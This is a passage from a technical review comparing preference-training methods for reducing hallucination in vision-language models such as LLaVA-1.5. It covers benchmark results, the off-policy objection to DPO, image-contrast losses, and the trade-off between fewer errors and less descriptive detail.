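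| GIFT, hallucinated claims (%), lower is better | Yin, Yu and colleagues | 23.39 | 23.43 |
| MMHal-Bench, score from 0 to 6, higher is better | Yang and colleagues | 2.01 | 1.89 |
| The same | Liu and colleagues | 2.26 | 1.97 |
| The same | Gu and colleagues | 2.01 | 1.97 |
| POPE adversarial, accuracy (%), higher is better | Yang and colleagues | 84.93 | 84.90 |
| AMBER yes/no questions, accuracy (%), higher is better | Liu and colleagues | 71.8 | 74.2 |
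| The same | Gu and colleagues | 71.7 | 75.2 |

One of the two AMBER description results shows a fall in hallucination and the other shows a rise, but both differences are smaller than the standard error of about 2 points. GIFT is the closest of these benchmarks to SHR because it also covers attributes and relations, and it shows no change. There is also little sign that the descriptions lost detail, as coverage went from 51.6 to 52.1 percent on AMBER in Yang's test and from 52.96 to 52.78 percent on GIFT.

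The exception is Object HalBench as Liu and colleagues ran it. They measured an improvement of 11.6 points, nearly three times the standard error for 300 cases, while Yang and colleagues found less than 2 points. The two groups got similar scores for the original model, so the baseline doesn't explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues used eight prompts, and HA-DPO may help more with some prompts than others, but neither paper tests this.

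All three MMHal-Bench scores are lower with HA-DPO, so they do not support the claim that hallucination fell. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so the lower scores hardly prove harm either.

The clearest gains, of 2.4 and 3.5 points, are on AMBER's yes/no questions. There are roughly 14,000 of these questions, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. F1 also rose, from 74.5 to 78.0 in Liu's table and from 74.3 to 79.9 in Gu's. But neither table includes the yes ratio, and answering "no" more often could account for some of the improvement, as it does on POPE.

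Yang's POPE result fits this explanation. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 84.93 percent on the adversarial subset in Yang's test and 79.76 percent in Zhao's, and this gap is three times the size of HA-DPO's reported gain. Yang's accuracy and precision figures imply that the original model answered yes to about 45 percent of the questions, compared with 61 percent in Zhao's test. A different prompt or a different way of reading the answers could cause such a gap. The original model had no excess of yes answers to correct in Yang's test, so HA-DPO lowered the yes ratio to about 43 percent and left accuracy unchanged.

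All of these tests are on LLaVA-1.5, so they say nothing about whether MiniGPT-4's much larger gains would hold up.

### A checklist for claims of reduced hallucination

- Compare the two versions of the model within one study, with the same prompt, decoding settings and judge. Baselines from other papers can differ by more than the claimed gain.
- Look for an error estimate that treats the image, rather than the sentence, as the unit. For a difference of two or three points, 200 images are too few.
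- For yes/no questions, ask for the yes ratio and recall as well as accuracy.
- For descriptions, ask for length and coverage, since a model can lower its hallucination rate by saying less.
- Give more weight to benchmarks whose judge and annotations played no part in building the training data.
- Read the scores for general ability model by model, and check whether the strongest model lost any.

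## Choosing between HA-DPO and later preference methods

Most later methods keep HA-DPO's combination of preference pairs and a DPO loss, but change the source of the two responses or what the loss compares. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, several of them cut the share of AMBER descriptions with an invented object from about 35 percent to between 11 and 17 percent, whereas HA-DPO left it roughly unchanged. Most of these methods train on text close to what the model would write anyway. Many also make the model mention fewer of the objects that are actually in the image.

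### Where the two responses come from

POVID and HALVA start from a correct answer and add errors to it, so the chosen response is as reliable as the reference answer and nobody has to find the model's mistakes. POVID has GPT-4V insert plausible mistakes, and it also collects rejected responses by showing the model distorted images. HALVA uses its own loss, which penalises only the false phrases. However, the model might never have made the inserted errors itself, and Yang and colleagues argue that its habitual errors therefore keep most of their probability. In their retest, POVID lowered the AMBER hallucination rate only from 34.7 to 34.3 percent.

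HA-DPO builds preference pairs by correcting errors in the model's own responses. RLHF-V uses human annotators to make the corrections, and its dataset has only 1,400 examples. HSA-DPO trains its own error detector on labels from GPT-4 and GPT-4V, so it needs fewer calls to commercial models. These pairs target mistakes the model has made, but the chosen responses contain wording it did not produce.

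The model can also write both responses. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) samples several answers to one prompt, changing only the random seed. A language model splits each answer into single claims, and an open vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, judges each claim as a yes/no question. The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the chosen response. Both responses share a style without any rewriting, and the team drops pairs until the average length difference is below one word. The trained model then writes the pairs for the next round, and the process runs for four rounds. This takes 48 hours of data collection and 6 hours of training on eight A100 GPUs, far more than HA-DPO's training run of an hour or two.

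CHAIR-DPO replaces the judge with an object detector. Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, sample two answers and choose the one in which the detector finds a larger share of the mentioned objects. They discard ties, which leaves 70,000 pairs. The detector recognises only a fixed set of object categories, so it can't penalise a wrong colour or relation.

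Unlike correction, sampling can leave errors in the better of the two answers. If both answers contain the same error, the model learns nothing about it from the pair.

### The off-policy objection

Yang and colleagues object to training on responses that the reference model would almost never write. The objective behind DPO penalises the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model:

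   KL(p ‖ p₀) = sum over all responses y of p(y) · log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

If the reference model's probability p₀(y) for some response approaches zero while the trained model's probability p(y) stays above zero, the KL divergence between the two models grows without limit. By this argument, DPO can never teach the model such a response.

Their second argument is that a pair's gradient can shrink to almost nothing while the preferred response is still very unlikely, because the implicit reward measures a response's probability relative to where it started. Suppose the model's own description has a log-probability of −60 and GPT-4V's corrected version has −200. Training raises the corrected version to −150 and leaves the other unchanged. With β = 0.1, the margin is now 5 and the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007, even though the corrected description is still e⁹⁰ times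 less probable than the original.

The strict impossibility result is an idealisation, because a language model's softmax gives every response a probability above zero, so the penalty is always finite. In the example, a reward advantage of 14 would close the original gap of 140 in log-probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a judge who picks the original description less than once in a million comparisons. DPO can in principle reach such a margin, because the loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, but the shrinking weight makes it impractical. It would also be enough for the model to learn from the pair that there is no dog and then describe the scene in its own words, without reproducing GPT-4V's description.

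Measurements support the weaker version of the claim. Yang and colleagues took 200 responses that GPT-4V had heavily revised and found that plain DPO hardly changed their average log-probability per token. After DPO, the 7B model diverged from the original by an average of 0.039 per token, compared with 0.371 after the remedy described below.

HA-DPO's style control doesn't address the objection that the responses are too different from what the model itself would write. Rewriting both responses in GPT-4's prose may even increase that difference, since the rejected response is no longer in the model's own words either. Lowering the probability of GPT-4's phrasing of an error may not do much to lower the probability of the model's own phrasing of it.

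### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

Yang and colleagues' remedy, OPA-DPO, makes the corrected responses likely under the model before preference training begins. The model answers 4,800 prompts, and GPT-4V, which is given the image and a reference answer, scores each sentence and changes the wrong ones as little as possible. Two epochs of supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers and corrected responses follow. The fine-tuned model is both the starting point and the reference model for four epochs of preference training.

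The AMBER hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell to 11.6 percent with the fine-tuning step, compared with 22.6 percent without it. Coverage was almost the same, at 47.9 and 48.0 percent, so the extra reduction didn't come from naming fewer real objects.

The ablation supports using both steps more strongly than it supports the theory that fine-tuning makes preference training more effective. Fine-tuning alone lowered the 7B model's rate from 34.7 to 23.2 percent, a drop of 11.5 points, and preference training alone lowered it by 12.1 points. Together, these drops would give a rate of 11.1 percent, about what the full method achieved, so the two steps could be helping independently. The 13B results fit the theory better, because the separate drops of 10.4 and 4.3 points would give a rate of 17.1 percent, but the full method reached 12.8 percent.

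### Experiments that swap the chosen response

Several groups have tested the objection more directly by keeping the same prompts and changing who writes the chosen response. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues replaced RLAIF-V's chosen responses with human-written corrections, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 10.1 to 25.7 percent.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*. Their method trains a classifier to label whole responses as hallucinated or not. It samples five responses per prompt and skips any prompt where all five get the same label, so that the chosen response is one the classifier considers free of hallucination. Replacing the chosen responses with reference answers raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 13.7 to 24.3 percent. They also argue that if the model's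 most probable next word is wrong, training on an unlikely outside word leaves the wrong word more probable than every other correct alternative. This argument doesn't consider that the outside word itself might become more probable than the wrong one.

The largest gap comes from AVES-DPO, introduced in *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026). Two object detectors and two Qwen3-VL models check the objects, attributes and relations in a response. The model that wrote the response then uses the results to rewrite it and adds missing details. On 200 hallucinated descriptions, GPT-4V's corrections had a much lower average log-probability per token than the originals, while the self-corrections had about the same. Training on 5,200 pairs with GPT-4V's corrections lowered the AMBER rate only from 32.5 to 31.7 percent, while training on self-corrections lowered it to 12.6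 percent.

Training on the model's own text worked better in all these experiments, but they changed more than one thing at a time. When an outside writer supplies the chosen response, it also differs in style from the model's rejected response, and HA-DPO's rewriting was meant to keep the model from learning that difference as a shortcut. In AVES-DPO, the self-corrections had to pass repeated checks, so the two sets of responses may also have differed in accuracy. None of the experiments used pairs like HA-DPO's, in which both responses are off-policy but share a style.

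Other results show that off-policy pairs can work. In Yu, Xu and colleagues' experiment, even a second round with reference answers halved the hallucination rate from 48.7 percent, its level after the first round. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that pairs sampled from one model, OmniLMM 12B, reduced hallucination in four others, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself. HSA-DPO trains on corrected responses, and its published AMBER hallucination rate of 13.4 percent on LLaVA-1.5-13B is close to OPA-DPO's 12.8 percent.

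Sampling from the model being trained is still the better default for anyone with a capable judge. HA-DPO's pairs can serve as a supplement, since Yu, Zhang and colleagues reduced hallucination further by adding them to RLAIF-V's own pairs.

### What the loss compares

mDPO tries to stop the model from learning the preference from the text alone. It adds a second term that keeps the response fixed and changes the image:

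L(image) = −log σ( β · log( p(y⁺ | m, x) / p₀(y⁺ | m, x) ) − β · log( p(y⁺ | m′, x) / p₀(y⁺ | m′, x) ) )

Here m′ is a damaged copy of the image m, for example a crop. The loss falls when the accurate response becomes more probable with the intact image than with the damaged one. A model that ignores the image can't lower the loss this way. mDPO also adds an anchor, a term that raises the probability of the chosen response independently of the rejected one, which directly counters likelihood displacement.

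Liu and colleagues show what goes wrong when the normalising terms don't cancel. If u is the difference inside σ above, the correct loss would be −log σ(u + c), with

   c = β · log Z(m, x) − β · log Z(m′, x)

Leaving out c is a flaw in the derivation, and its practical effect is to weight the pairs wrongly. Because c doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, the direction of each pair's gradient stays the same, but the pair's weight becomes σ(−u) instead of σ(−u − c). With u = 0 and c = 2, for instance, a pair gets a weight of 0.5 when it should get 0.12.

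Their alternative, SymMPO, finds a similar second image and writes an accurate response for it. It treats each response as chosen for its own image and rejected for the other, so every comparison stays within one image and the terms cancel.

Liu and colleagues trained plain DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same 21,400 image-prompt pairs. Comparing images, as mDPO and SymMPO do, helped with AMBER's yes/no questions, where accuracy was 71.3 percent for DPO, 80.6 for mDPO and 82.6 for SymMPO. Plain DPO did best in detailed descriptions on Object HalBench, with a hallucination rate of 12.9 percent, compared with 19.9 for mDPO and 19.5 for SymMPO. Liu and colleagues suspect the cause is errors about fine details in the captions behind their training data. But plain DPO learned from the same captions, so these errors alone don't explain why it did better.

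OPA-DPO also includes an image term, which masks 30 percent of the pixels. Removing this term raised the 7B model's AMBER rate from 11.6 to 15.4 percent, and the share of descriptions in which the model got stuck repeating itself from 0.6 to 15.7 percent. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to three versions of the image. Its method, OPPO, enlarges the regions the model attends to for a given question, and trains the model to assign the accurate answer the highest probability with the enlarged view and the lowest with a degraded one.

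Other methods keep the comparison but change how much each pair or word counts. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) found in *DA-DPO* that DPO overfits to pairs that are easy to tell apart. They use two existing models, LLaVA and CLIP (which scores how well a text matches an image), to estimate how easy each pair is. They then multiply β by a factor between 1 and 2, which is highest for the easiest pairs. A larger β increases a pair's effect on training at first, but makes that effect fade sooner. With their base β of 0.2, a pair with a factor of 2 has less effect than one with a factor of 1 once the gap between the two responses' changes in log-probability exceeds about 4.4.

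On a dataset of 180,000 pairs, plain DPO left LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER rate at 35.7 percent and DA-DPO lowered it to 28.0. DA-DPO also avoided most of the damage to general ability. On GQA, a visual reasoning benchmark, accuracy fell from 62.0 to 45.3 percent with DPO but only to 59.8 with DA-DPO. Deleting the easiest quarter of the pairs didn't help and gave an AMBER rate of 37.8 percent.

*Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to individual words in the chosen response that the model should have read from the image but tends to guess from the surrounding text.

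### Fewer errors and less detail

The table shows AMBER description scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after training. Lower hallucination rates and higher coverage are better.

| Method | Training examples | Source of feedback | Hallucination rate (%) | Coverage (%) | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | 6,000 (about 16,000 with question-answer pairs) | GPT-4 | 34.7 → 35.6 | 51.6 → 52.1 | Yang and colleagues |
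| POVID | 17,000 | GPT-4V | 34.7 → 34.3 | 51.6 → 51.3 | Yang and colleagues |
| HALVA | 21,500 | GPT-4V or Gemini (sources differ) | 34.7 → 32.2 | 51.6 → 53.0 | Yang and colleagues, citing HALVA's paper |
| mDPO | 10,000 | GPT-4V | 34.7 → 24.5 | 51.6 → 52.4 | Yang and colleagues, citing mDPO's paper |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 | LLaVA-NeXT | 34.7 → 16.2 | 51.6 → 50.4 | Yang and colleagues |
| OPA-DPO | 4,800 | GPT-4V | 34.7 → 11.6 | 51.6 → 47.9 | Yang and colleagues |
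| Hallucination classifier | 6,400 | Fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B | 34.7 → 13.6 | 51.6 → 48.6 | Yu, Xu and colleagues |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | 70,000 | Object detector | 35.0 → 14.7 | 51.7 → 46.6 | Compagnoni and colleagues |
| SENTINEL | 8,600 | Listed as "self" | 32.5 → 14.6 | 50.5 → 43.7 | Lim and colleagues |
| AVES-DPO | 5,200 | Detectors and Qwen3-VL | 32.5 → 12.6 | 50.5 → 40.8 | Lim and colleagues |
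| DA-DPO | 180,000 | Existing pairs, weighted by CLIP and LLaVA | 36.4 → 28.0 | 51.0 → 57.4 | Qiu and colleagues |

Small differences between rows from different papers mean little, because the papers report rates from 32.5 to 40.4 percent for the original model alone. HA-DPO's listed scores vary even more. Compagnoni and colleagues give a rate of 30.9 percent, while Qiu and colleagues give 19.7 percent with a coverage of only 33.6.

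Many of the largest reductions in hallucination come with a loss of detail. With OPA-DPO, coverage fell from 51.6 to 47.9 percent, so the model mentioned about 7 percent fewer of the annotated objects. With AVES-DPO, it fell by about a fifth, from 50.5 to 40.8 percent, even though the method has a step for adding missing details. REVERSE, another method in Compagnoni and colleagues' comparison, reached a hallucination rate of 10.2 percent, but its coverage was 26.9 percent.

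The share of mentioned objects that are invented helps separate accuracy from brevity. With OPA-DPO, this share fell from 7.7 to 2.2 percent, so the model did become more accurate about what it mentioned. AVES-DPO has a lower hallucination rate per description than SENTINEL, a 2025 method that also samples its pairs from the model, but a larger share of the objects it mentions is invented (3.3 percent against 2.9). Its advantage per description therefore seems to come from mentioning fewer objects.

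Users of CHAIR-DPO can adjust this trade-off through β. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2 reduced the hallucination rate from 18.4 to 14.7 percent and coverage from 48.7 to 46.6. Where missing objects also matter, as in descriptions for blind users, RLAIF-V may be preferable to AVES-DPO because its coverage is higher (50.4 versus 40.8), although it also hallucinates more (16.2 versus 12.6 percent).

Preference training can reduce hallucination without making descriptions less detailed. DA-DPO raised coverage by 6 points, while the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 7.8 to 4.3 percent. Zou and colleagues report that OPPO raised coverage from 50.1 to 59.3 percent and cut the hallucination rate from 40.4 to 14.9 percent.

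### Newer models

Most of these comparisons still use LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, and the gains may not carry over to newer models. On Qwen2.5-VL, Zou and colleagues measured an AMBER hallucination rate of 21.1 percent before training, 20.5 with DPO, 20.8 with mDPO and 19.2 with OPPO. The standard error of each difference is about 1.8 points, so even OPPO's improvement is uncertain. Qiu and colleagues found more room for improvement in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which writes much fuller descriptions. DA-DPO lowered its hallucination rate from 70.4 to 51.8 percent, but coverage also fell, from 74.8 to 64.1.

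A newer model may already have had preference training. The InternVL family is associated with mixed preference optimization, which combines preference losses with supervised training and aims mainly to improve reasoning. Yu, Zhang and colleagues showed that RLAIF-V's data reduces hallucination in MiniCPM-V and MiniCPM-V 2, two small open models. Neither example shows that a current release was trained specifically to reduce hallucination. A second round of similar training may have little left to correct, so anyone planning to add such training should first check the release's training report and measure the model's hallucination rate and coverage.
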